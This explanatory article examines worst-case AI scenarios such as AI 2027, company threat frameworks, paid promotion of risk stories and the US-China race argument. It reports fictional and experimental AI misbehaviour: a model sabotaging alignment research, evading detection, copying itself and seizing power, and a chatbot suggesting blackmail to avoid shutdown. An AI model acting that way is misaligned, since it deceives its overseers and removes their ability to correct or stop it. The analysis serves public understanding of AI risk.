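# Worst-case AI scenarios and their use to justify investment and policy

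## What worst-case AI scenarios are, how they are written and how they spread

A worst-case AI scenario describes events, near the severe end of what its author thinks possible, in which artificial intelligence causes great harm or helps people cause it. Some scenarios are a paragraph in a company's safety policy, while others are long narratives with dates, charts and invented characters. The best known of recent years, *AI 2027*, follows a fictional American company month by month until, in one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. Only some authors give a probability for the events they describe.

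People with opposing goals use these accounts. A company that wants permission for a data centre, or an official who wants a larger defence budget, can describe a future in which China gets powerful AI first. A group that wants safety laws or a pause can describe one in which AI slips out of human control. Two terms recur in both kinds of story. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though authors set different thresholds for it. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all of those tasks. People who study and campaign about the dangers of such systems usually call their field AI safety.

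### Scenario, forecast, threat model, stress test

A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event, such as a 50 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2030. The accuracy of such forecasts can be measured, at least over many of them. A scenario describes how one event leads to the next, and its author may think the whole sequence is improbable but still worth describing.

A threat model is narrower. It describes how a particular actor could use a particular capability to cause harm, and a company uses it to decide what to test and guard against. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, traces the practice to cybersecurity and national security in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). A stress test begins with a plan or an institution. Bank supervisors, for instance, assume a crash in house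 prices and calculate which banks would run out of capital. The exercise can expose a weak bank even if nobody thinks the crash is likely.

One publication can be several of these at once. *AI 2027* is a narrative with a column of numerical forecasts beside it, and its authors also run a wargame that starts partway through the plot. Every wrong detail counts against it as a forecast, but most hardly affect its use for testing a plan.

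Scenarios also differ in where the danger comes from. In a capability scenario, it comes from what the AI system becomes able to do. In the first half of *AI 2027*, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a company's safety team finds that its new model could break into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection, but the team cannot tell whether it ever would. In a misuse scenario, people do the harm with AI's help. An earlier model in the same story could give terrorists substantial help in designing a biological weapon, and the company reassures the government that the model will refuse. The source of the danger affects which remedies could work, because screening customers may stop a terrorist but does nothing about a model that copies itself.

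### The making of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In August 2021 he had written a shorter scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He had meant to continue it to AGI but, in the introduction that Manuel reposted, admits he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. *AI 2027* was the continuation. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call it their best guess about what superhuman AI might look like, and say they aim for accuracy and recommend nothing.

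In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that are good at speeding up AI research. By early 2027 they have nearly automated programming, and China steals the best agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With China now close behind, OpenBrain's systems improve themselves and become superintelligent by the end of the year. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research on alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals match its makers' intentions. Someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, they continue. The AI builds a successor loyal to itself, spreads through government and industry, directs the construction of robot factories and makes a sham peace deal with its Chinese counterpart. In 2030 it kills almost all humans with a biological weapon.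 In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, and the American AI shares human goals. It makes a deal with a Chinese AI that doesn't share those goals.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview the AI safety podcast published in August 2026, forecaster and co-author Eli Lifland explained how the team wrote the scenario. Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, joined about six months later, and the work took another nine months. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student working part time, did the forecasts of computing power and security. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process.

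For the period up to the end of 2026, the team mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvement and scores on standard tests. After that, the trends are not much use for forecasting, because the AI in the scenario has begun to speed up AI research, which in turn produces better AI. The authors note this change in a box in the text. They thought progress from a competent AI engineer to an AI that beats everyone at everything could be up to about five times slower or faster than they wrote it.

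Wargames filled some of the gap. In these tabletop exercises, 8 to 14 people play governments and companies for four hours. The game starts in April 2027 in the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen it. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the game starts there because it is the last moment in the plot that feels to the group like anything near a robust prediction. Every game includes cyberattacks. In some, China invades Taiwan, and a few end in world war. The group has variously reported "more than a dozen" exercises, about 25 that informed the scenario, and over 30 runs of the game in all, perhaps because it kept playing. The games record what informed players find believable. They don't show whether a president would behave like a player in a four-hour session, and the later chapters depend on that.

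The team sent drafts to more than 100 people, according to the front page, or to hundreds, according to the About page. Reviewers who agreed to be named include Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research who worries about its dangers, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims that current methods will lead to AGI. Their names are evidence that the team sought out disagreement, but not that the reviewers believed the result. In his published endorsement, Bengio remarks that nobody has a crystal ball. The team also offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have changed the story substantially, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario.

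The narrative has numerical appendices on computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff (how fast AI goes from automating research to superintelligence), the goals that AI systems might acquire, and security. According to Lifland, some of these analyses shaped the story more than others. The team did most of the computing forecast early and used it directly in the text, where the numbers were easy to adjust. For the AI's goals, they listed hypotheses and put the most likely one into the plot. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the climax to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have meant rewriting a great deal, so the team changed little. The takeoff model did help to space the milestones, but Lifland says these two appendices otherwise mainly explain the authors' reasoning.

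The date in the title therefore has a simpler origin than the appendices suggest. When the writing began, 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive, and by publication his median had already moved later. The story and the timelines model are not independent evidence for 2027, because the same people held the view before they modelled it, though this does not make the model wrong.

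Scott Alexander, who writes the widely read blog *Astral Codex Ten*, joined the project to make the scenario readable. Alexander spent less time on it than any other author but rewrote several drafts, including the last. Lifland thinks this was probably a very large part of the project's success. On the website, the team jokes that Alexander wrote the fun parts and they wrote the boring ones. After publication, Alexander also helped with the group's blog and told *Astral Codex Ten* readers about plans to move most AI posts to it for a while.

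The second ending was also an addition, which the team wrote after reaching the catastrophic one. It starts from roughly the same premises, but things go better, partly through luck in several places. Lifland says they wrote it to see what success would require, to reach more kinds of reader, and to avoid looking more certain of doom than they were. They also tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if alignment needed more than a two- or three-month delay, but could not produce one that seemed realistic to them.

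Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes on AI risk, asked why the AI in the slowdown branch of *AI 2027* does nothing to defend itself once the company has caught it misbehaving. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, lead author Kokotajlo calls this a good objection and says he had considered it before publication. The scene stayed because there were a few ways it could make sense. For example, the AI might be very good at research but bad at office politics, or the committee might act before the AI finds out. That is a reasonable way to finish a story, but weaker support for the claim that events would go that way.

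### Detail against likelihood

Every detail an author adds makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a scenario contains ten independent details and each has an 80 percent chance, all ten come true about one time in nine. Lifland says the team aimed to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail it had chosen. On the large points, such as whether the AI turns against its makers and how far the government gets involved, they tried to write what they thought most likely. For finer details, they made specific guesses that they knew would probably be wrong. Lifland recalls giving the AI's exact goals in the story perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right.

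Writing the scenario in detail was riskier than keeping it vague. The argument for detail is that it gives other people something to disagree with and exposes gaps that an author could skip over with a general statement ("there will be some sort of AI takeover"). The failed attempts to write a more robust happy ending are a fair example of what this method can reveal.

A scenario can also go wrong by leaving out too many unlikely events. Suppose the chance of some drastic event in any given month is 3 percent. An author who always writes down the most likely outcome will leave it out every month, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52 percent. The resulting story is calmer than reality is likely to be. Lifland suspects that *AI 2027* made this mistake and should have included more odd events, though each would have given critics something to mock.

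The omissions also may not cancel out. The group's blog post supposes that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and mass public unrest each have a 30 percent chance of happening. None is likely enough to be included in the scenario, but all of them would slow AI down, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 66 percent. A scenario that follows the most likely path at each step will therefore tend to place AI advances too early, even if its author has judged every step correctly.

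### How companies choose their threat scenarios

AI companies also write scenarios, but they use them for safety planning. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve of them published safety frameworks, which set out the catastrophic risks they will look for and how they plan to respond. A company usually starts from a harm and works back to the events that could cause it, whereas *AI 2027* works forward from the present. Meta, for example, says it picks catastrophic outcomes and then the threat scenarios that might enable them, in exercises with its staff and sometimes outside experts.

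In February 2025, Meta adopted a framework (archived by AGORA as *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, 2025) that set four criteria for an outcome. It had to be plausible, catastrophic, impossible to achieve with existing tools, and either immediate or irremediable. To see how these criteria filter threats, suppose someone proposes a threat in which a criminal gang uses an AI system to shut down hospital computers across a whole country.

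| Criterion | The question | A version of the hospital attack that drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Can the company trace a path from the AI to the harm and simulate it? | "The AI turns off the hospitals", with no account of how it gets in |
| Catastrophic | Is the damage vast and devastating? | One clinic loses its booking system for an afternoon |
| Not achievable with existing tools | Could the same gang do this today, at the same scale and cost, without the AI? | The gang could rent ready-made ransomware and get the same result |
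| Immediate or irremediable | Does the harm strike at once, or lie beyond repair? | Hospitals get a week's warning and restore their backups before patients suffer |

The third test matters most in practice, or at least causes the most argument. It measures uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other available tools. A frightening demonstration can fail this test if a search engine would have helped as much. The fourth test excludes harms that build slowly and leave time for repair, including much of what ordinary people fear from AI, such as the gradual loss of jobs.

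The race ending of *AI 2027* would probably fail the first of these filters, because nobody can simulate a superintelligence. Human extinction is, however, catastrophic and irremediable, and no existing tool lets an AI company cause it by accident. Meta's original framework did not cover such a scenario. It covered six outcomes in two domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, as the forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* noted on its release. One outcome was an AI that breaks into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. In April 2026 Meta announced a replacement in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which adds loss of control, a danger that had previously appeared mainly in narratives like Kokotajlo's.

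A company's threat model has no plot or date, but it can carry legal weight. California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. The European Union's code of practice for AI asks its signatories to submit theirs. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has yet identified. This limits the method, because it can assess only the risks that somebody has proposed. Long narratives are one way to find new ones, whatever their faults as predictions.

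### How the stories travel

*AI 2027* drew an unusually large audience for a document with five technical appendices. Within a few weeks, almost a million people had visited the website, by the group's count, and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo also appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and with the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. He complained on the podcast of Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that very few people were thinking about superintelligence through "actual concrete stories". The team gave talks at Harvard, at OpenAI and at the Federation of American Scientists. Lifland puts the attention at about the 90th percentile of what the authors had expected.

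AI 2027 reached officials by several routes. Congressional staff took part in the wargames, alongside journalists and researchers from the leading AI companies. According to 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), by July 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo, and US Vice President JD Vance had claimed to have read the scenario. Even if Vance did read it, that is weak evidence that it changed a decision.

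The scenario reached its largest audience through video. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and treats AI risk as a priority, turned it into a YouTube film and hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views. The film had 8.9 million by December 2025, according to the organisation's *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context*, and more than 10 million by the following March, when Messinger and Floyd (2026) announced a film of another extinction scenario in *New Video*. The first film cost about $160,000, including staff time, or 11 cents per hour of viewing. Its makers attribute its success partly to its production quality and partly to its story form, which keeps people watching to find out what happens.

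A scenario loses some detail with each retelling. The average viewer watched 29 percent of the film, or roughly ten minutes, which probably included little about the uncertainty of takeoff models. A commenter on the retrospective objected that the film left out how heavily the conclusions depend on the authors' guesses. The producers concede that they do not yet know how to measure whether watching the film changes anything.

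A scenario's packaging can matter more to its spread than its content. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes how Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told fellow creators about a film that flopped at first. It covered an experiment at Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Spartz then found a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper and replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the film went on to reach 10 million views. Someone who sees only that title learns something rather different from someone who reads the paper.

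### Who pays for the telling

These scenarios spread partly on their own and partly because organisations pay to spread them. Among those warning about AI, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, pays people who already have a following to make videos, newsletters and podcasts. According to the page of the institute's *Digital Media Accelerator*, creators must disclose the support, and since September 2026 the programme has given priority to a few topics, including how humans could lose control of advanced AI and "what those scenarios could look like". The Philadelphia Inquirer counted 30 funded projects by April 2026 and found a planned budget of $100,000 a month on the application form. In May the institute also published a $250,000 grant, the *AI Narrative Project* (2026), to interest storytellers in the mass media.

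ControlAI, a British group that wants governments to act on the risk of extinction from AI, has found that it reaches more people through other YouTube channels than through its own. Its channel drew about 8,000 views across 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. Sponsors sometimes help write the script. The announcement *RA x ControlAI video* credits the text of one animated film to a writer at the studio, Rational Animations, and to ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, with several rounds of revision from the group.

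A small industry now trains people to do this work. The Frame Fellowship ran an eight-week programme that required members to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society, a subject that covered job losses as well as catastrophe. Its next intake had 14 creators chosen from hundreds of applicants, according to *Meet the Fellows*. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* advertised twenty paid places and claimed that a dollar spent on such videos buys about 120 minutes of attention. A funding appeal on Manifund, a site where donors back small projects, offered to recruit creators with 10,000 to 100,000 followers and listed partnerships with ControlAI and two other safety organisations to "distribute their topics". In *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Open Philanthropy, a larger donor, lists YouTube videos and podcasts among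 the projects it may fund.

Supporters of the AI industry also pay for attention, in larger known amounts and with shorter messages. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, presented itself as the way to keep the United States ahead in AI in its 2025 launch statement, carried by Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). By February 2026 it had raised more than $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026). The 500,000 supporters in that headline belong to its sister organisation, Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

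Many of those supporters came through adverts on Google and Meta. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used the companies' advertising records to show that Build American AI spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on adverts asking people to leave their contact details and help the industry "beat China". If the adverts brought in 500,000 names, each name cost a little over a dollar. By late August 2026 the group had about $50 million in hand and was starting a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Some of the industry's adverts don't invoke a threat. TechNet's *AI for America is a $25 million initiative*, a release from an association of technology executives, introduces television and online adverts about how AI improves lives and keeps people safe.

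These totals are not directly comparable, because a political fund pays for much more than advertising and there is no public total for what safety donors spend on content. Judging by the public sums, the industry's side has far more to spend. The Future of Life Institute's planned $100,000 a month comes to $1.2 million a year. Readers can't tell much about whether a message is true from the fact that someone paid for it, but payment does explain why some messages appear so often. A million views of a sponsored film are therefore poor evidence that a million people were already worried.

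### From a story to a budget or a law

Getting from a scenario to a decision takes several steps, which speakers often combine. *AI 2027* describes a theft of model weights, which establishes at most that such a theft is possible. Someone then has to claim a likelihood, for instance that it will probably happen within two years. The next step is a remedy, which could be government-grade security at data centres, faster development so that a stolen model is soon out of date, or slower development until security is good enough. The last step is a request that a legislature or an investor can grant, such as an appropriation, a permit, a statute or a round of funding.

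Each step needs separate evidence. Showing that a theft is possible does not show that it is probable, and showing that it is probable does not show which of three incompatible remedies would work. A vivid account of the event does not support the later steps, though it can easily seem to. Kokotajlo and colleagues formally go no further than the event's likelihood. Build American AI's adverts go almost directly to the request and refer to the event only in the two words about China.

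People take one of four positions, depending on their view of these steps. Supporters of the race argument say a rival will gain decisive power from AI unless their own side builds it first, so they ask for chips, electricity and money. Under the restraint argument, the chance of catastrophe justifies slowing, restricting or closely supervising development. Supporters of the planning view would use scenarios to test plans and expose weaknesses, but they deny that a scenario can justify a policy by itself. Proponents of the hype critique dispute the first steps. They say talk of catastrophe exaggerates what AI can do and serves the people who build, fund or study the technology.

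## The case for building first, before a rival does

People who make the race argument often share their opponents' fear of superintelligence. They expect it soon, think its makers could lose control of it, and conclude that the United States and its allies should build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case in his 165-page 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made a more cautious one. Many other people in the industry skip most of this reasoning and mention China mainly to oppose a regulation, as campaigners did against California's AI safety bill, SB 1047.

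### The four premises

The argument for building first assumes that AGI is near, that progress will then be sudden, that the first country to reach AGI will gain lasting dominance, and that an authoritarian winner would be a catastrophe. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the first three ideas became popular among US policymakers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

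Predictions that powerful AI is near make the argument urgent. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* about China, Aschenbrenner puts AGI at around 2027, with a question mark. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that another year or two of current trends would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He cites the progress of AI models over four years, from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

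Whether withholding chips from China can work also depends on when AGI arrives. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei estimates that China is several years behind the United States in making the best chips in quantity, and he expects the critical period to fall within those years. If AGI is 20 years off, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the chips American companies buy today will be obsolete long before AGI arrives. That leaves only the ordinary case for having a competitive industry. Part of the Trump administration holds roughly this view. Its adviser Sriram Krishnan has dismissed imminent AGI as a distraction, and some of his colleagues define winning as getting the world to use American technology.

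A short lead in AI becomes valuable when progress is sudden. Suppose that AI systems double in some measure of ability every year and that one country is six months ahead. Its systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's, and if progress stays gradual, the rival merely has a worse product for six months. If AI then begins to improve itself and the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month lead makes the leader's systems 64 times as capable as the rival's. Aschenbrenner calls this phase an intelligence explosion and thinks a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. Amodei writes of a "runaway advantage", because each generation of AI can help design the next.

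Speed can also help the country that is behind, because if it steals an automated AI researcher, it could use the copy to start its own intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner admits this and adds that if the country takes fewer precautions, it might even overtake the one it stole from.

The argument depends most on its third premise, lasting dominance. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, which he uses to illustrate a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, yet the American-led coalition beat it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000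 tanks. If superintelligence packs a century of military invention into a decade, each year of lead is worth about ten ordinary years, so a two-year lead would match the coalition's technological advantage in the Gulf War.

The comparison has two obvious problems. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition already had its better equipment in the field, whereas a country with a two-year lead in AI would still have to manufacture whatever its AI designed. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would speed up production, better sensors would find missile submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and missile defences would stop the remaining missiles. These are guesses about weapons that nobody has built. Amodei lists some similar methods but makes a noticeably weaker claim, treating dominance as a possibility rather than the expected result. He says only that he is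 "not totally sure" the nuclear deterrent would hold, and that the stakes are too high to rely on it.

If deterrence survives, the country that comes second may be poorer and weaker but can still refuse orders. Part of the argument would still hold, because Amodei also fears a standoff in which several blocs each use AI to repress their own people. But an American lead does little for people in the other blocs, so this fear is a better reason for refusing to sell chips to autocracies than for developing AI faster.

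The last premise explains why it matters who wins. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse to shoot. Both writers think AI could remove that check. Aschenbrenner describes robot police loyal to one leader and an AI that examines every citizen for signs of dissent, and concludes that such a regime might never fall. He prefers a democratic winner because he doesn't know what the right values are and trusts societies that can correct their mistakes.

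Much of the reason to hurry disappears if an American government would abuse the same power just as badly. Amodei concedes some of this. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors who worry him, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies fourth, which he calls "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one.

The argument also assumes, though supporters say so less often, that the winner can control what it builds. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the United States stays ahead of China and nearly everyone dies anyway. Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that racing as an alliance is against American security interests, whatever one thinks of China. Aschenbrenner accepts that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence. He thinks the problem is solvable, but the chapter summaries of *Situational Awareness* on his blog, For Our Posterity, warn that failure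 "could easily be catastrophic".

### How a lead could buy safety

Aschenbrenner sees the danger of losing control of AI as another reason to be ahead. He thinks developers may need to pause for something like six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move a large share of their computing power to alignment research. In his view, a country with a two-year lead could do this and stay in front, but one with a two-month lead could not, and would probably press on out of fear of its rival.

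Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty as the alternative because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. Nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s partly because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built a few hundred more gained little. A country would have far more reason to cheat on an AI treaty if a few months of secret work could bring dominance. He therefore wants the United States to pull ahead first and then offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

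The strongest part of the case is that a leader could use its lead to slow down, but it would have to do so when speed is most valuable, with only a rough idea of how far behind its rivals are. A country's lead may also be much larger than any one company's. If American labs are two years ahead of China but two months ahead of each other, none of them can safely pause for six months on its own. The argument for racing China therefore depends on a government strong enough to make them all pause.

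### What the advocates asked for

Aschenbrenner's most urgent request was for better security at American AI labs. Unless they improved it radically, he expected them to leak the key breakthroughs for AGI within 12 to 24 months. He also wanted companies to work with the military and the intelligence agencies, and to build their largest data centres in the United States rather than in dictatorships that offer easy money. The biggest of these centres would cost a trillion dollars and need about 100 gigawatts of power. Hanania, in *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, describes some of the security proposals as low-hanging fruit. They do seem to depend less on Aschenbrenner's argument than the other requests do, since a company can have good reasons to protect its model weights even if AGI is decades away.

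In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first recommendation is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, named after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The commission wanted Congress to fund the program and allow broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the top grade in a system that makes manufacturers fill defence orders before others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. One of them, Jacob Helberg, later joined the State Department, and Transformer describes him as an adviser to the head of Palantir, a military software company.

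The commission's definition of AGI describes two different levels of capability. It begins with systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains and ends with systems that beat the sharpest human minds at every task. The first is close to the usual meaning of AGI, while the second is closer to superintelligence. Years could separate the two, so a programme meant to reach AGI first should probably specify which one it is aiming for. The report's introduction lists AI with aviation, batteries and robotics among the industries China wants to dominate. That is a reason to worry about Chinese industrial policy, but it doesn't show that China has a crash programme for AGI.

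Amodei proposes an alliance of democracies. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called it an "entente", an idea he credited to a draft from the think tank RAND. The allies would build AI quickly, keep the best chips from their rivals, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they joined. In the more detailed June 2026 version, members would trade chips and chip-making machines freely among themselves, defend one another against AI attacks, and agree not to use AI for mass repression. Each country would keep authority over its own affairs, and Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. He supports two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tighter export controls.

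In the same essay, Amodei calls for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, with government power to block their release. So he doesn't think beating China requires leaving American companies unregulated. Testing could let China catch up if it delayed American models by more than their lead, though Amodei would presumably answer that chip controls make the lead long enough.

OpenAI made the broadest use of the argument in its comments on the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. The document mentions China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and does so in every policy proposal. OpenAI cites the need to beat China as its reason for building data centres faster, expanding government use of AI, and loosening copyright limits on training data. More data centres would plainly help a country in a contest over computing power, but the case for the copyright change also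 depends on a separate claim, that American models would fall behind without the disputed material.

### The essay's hedge fund

Aschenbrenner also invested on the basis of his forecast. In 2024 he started a hedge fund called Situational Awareness, after the essay, with about $225 million, according to the German stock-market article *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the fund had $1.5 billion by October 2025. The fund bought shares in memory-chip makers and data-centre operators, and borrowed heavily to buy more.

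Borrowing nearly destroyed the fund. A fund that holds four dollars of shares for every dollar of its own money loses about two-thirds of that money when the shares fall 17 percent. In July 2026 traders began to doubt that AI spending would pay off, some memory-chip shares fell by about 30 percent, and banks demanded more collateral. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that the fund sold most of its public holdings to Citadel, a larger hedge fund, at more than 10 percent below the market price. The fund lost 67 percent that month.

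By 19 November the fund managed more than $10 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. Roytburg puts its peak at $45 billion and Hedgeweek at more than $20 billion. The German article explains that the higher figure included loans and private holdings. A third figure, $1.58 billion, covers only the positions in one regulatory filing, as Singh notes in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*. Despite the crash, the fund was up 88.5 percent for the year to the end of September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, though AI shares fell again in October. US regulators have subpoenaed major banks about the fund, Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) report in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*.

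The fund's gains and crash are weak evidence about the race argument. The fund makes money when demand for chips and electricity rises, which can happen whether or not China is racing and whether or not the first AGI brings dominance. But the fund gives Aschenbrenner a large financial interest in the spending his essay recommends. The essay came before the fund, which weakens but does not remove the suspicion that he wrote it to attract investors. He is also not entirely independent of Amodei. The fund has held an estimated $5 billion of Anthropic, and Roytburg's article is about Aschenbrenner's wedding to Amodei's chief of staff.

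### The 2017 pitch

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was using the race argument to ask for money years before ChatGPT. At a meeting with American intelligence officials in 2017, he described a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" that was already under way, and asked for billions in public money so that his company could keep up. The intelligence agencies found no evidence of any such project, and one official, quoted by Transformer, concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the episode in the *New Yorker* in April 2026, in an investigation whose title asks whether Altman can be trusted (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*). *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises it.

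China's State Council did publish a plan that year to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence circles noticed immediately. But a public target for an industry is very different from a crash programme to build AGI. Most audiences can't check a claim about a foreign government's hidden project. Altman made this one to people who could, and it failed. That is a good reason to ask for evidence when an AI company describes a Chinese programme, but it doesn't show what China has been doing in the nine years since.

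### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". He and three others wrote the research behind Transformer's article, which argues that American companies and officials created much of the story. Their history starts with the Chinese plan of 2017, but nearly every speaker after that is American. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that restrictions on technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. A federal commission gave a similar warning in 2021 while asking for more defence spending on AI. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, the chief executive of Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, bought a full page of the *Washington Post* to tell the president that America must win "the AI War".

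All this shows who benefits from the story, but a contractor who benefits from it can still be right, so evidence from China itself is more useful. The government's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on getting existing AI into factories and services, to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. State planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine, technologies that many countries can have at once. Perhaps most importantly, the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI at scale would probably require.

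Funding follows the same pattern. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they want to build AGI, has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Comparing one Chinese start-up with an unusually rich American one exaggerates the gap somewhat, but the article's experts agree that Chinese developers put more effort into efficiency and adoption.

Supporters of the race argument have some newer evidence. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer's article treats the wording as cautious, and it is, but this top-level plan does mention AGI, which the AI+ Initiative did not. The Chinese term complicates both readings, because it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests wide usefulness more than superhuman ability.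 The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have joined the head of Zhipu in saying they want AGI.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says Chinese companies spend less because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so betting everything on scale would make little sense. To critics of the race story, the lower spending shows that China has chosen a different path. To Amodei, it would show that chip controls work, and that China might choose the American path if it could buy the chips. Under either explanation, a country short of chips would concentrate on efficiency and applications, so China's current behaviour cannot show which is right.

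The most serious reply is that intentions can change faster than capabilities. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that China will race once its leaders understand what AGI would mean, and that it could then catch up, though he does not claim it was already racing in 2024. His example is Google, which looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared and was a serious competitor a year and a half later. China has built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. It could also steal what it had not developed itself, since he thinks the essential ideas behind a leading model could be explained in an hour's phone call.

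This makes the argument hard to refute with Chinese policy documents, and also rather hard to test. Supporters can take silence about AGI as a sign that Beijing hasn't yet recognised its importance, and any mention of it as a sign that Beijing is starting to. To make the argument testable, a supporter has to say what China would be doing by a given date if it were right. One reasonable prediction would be that China centralises its computing.

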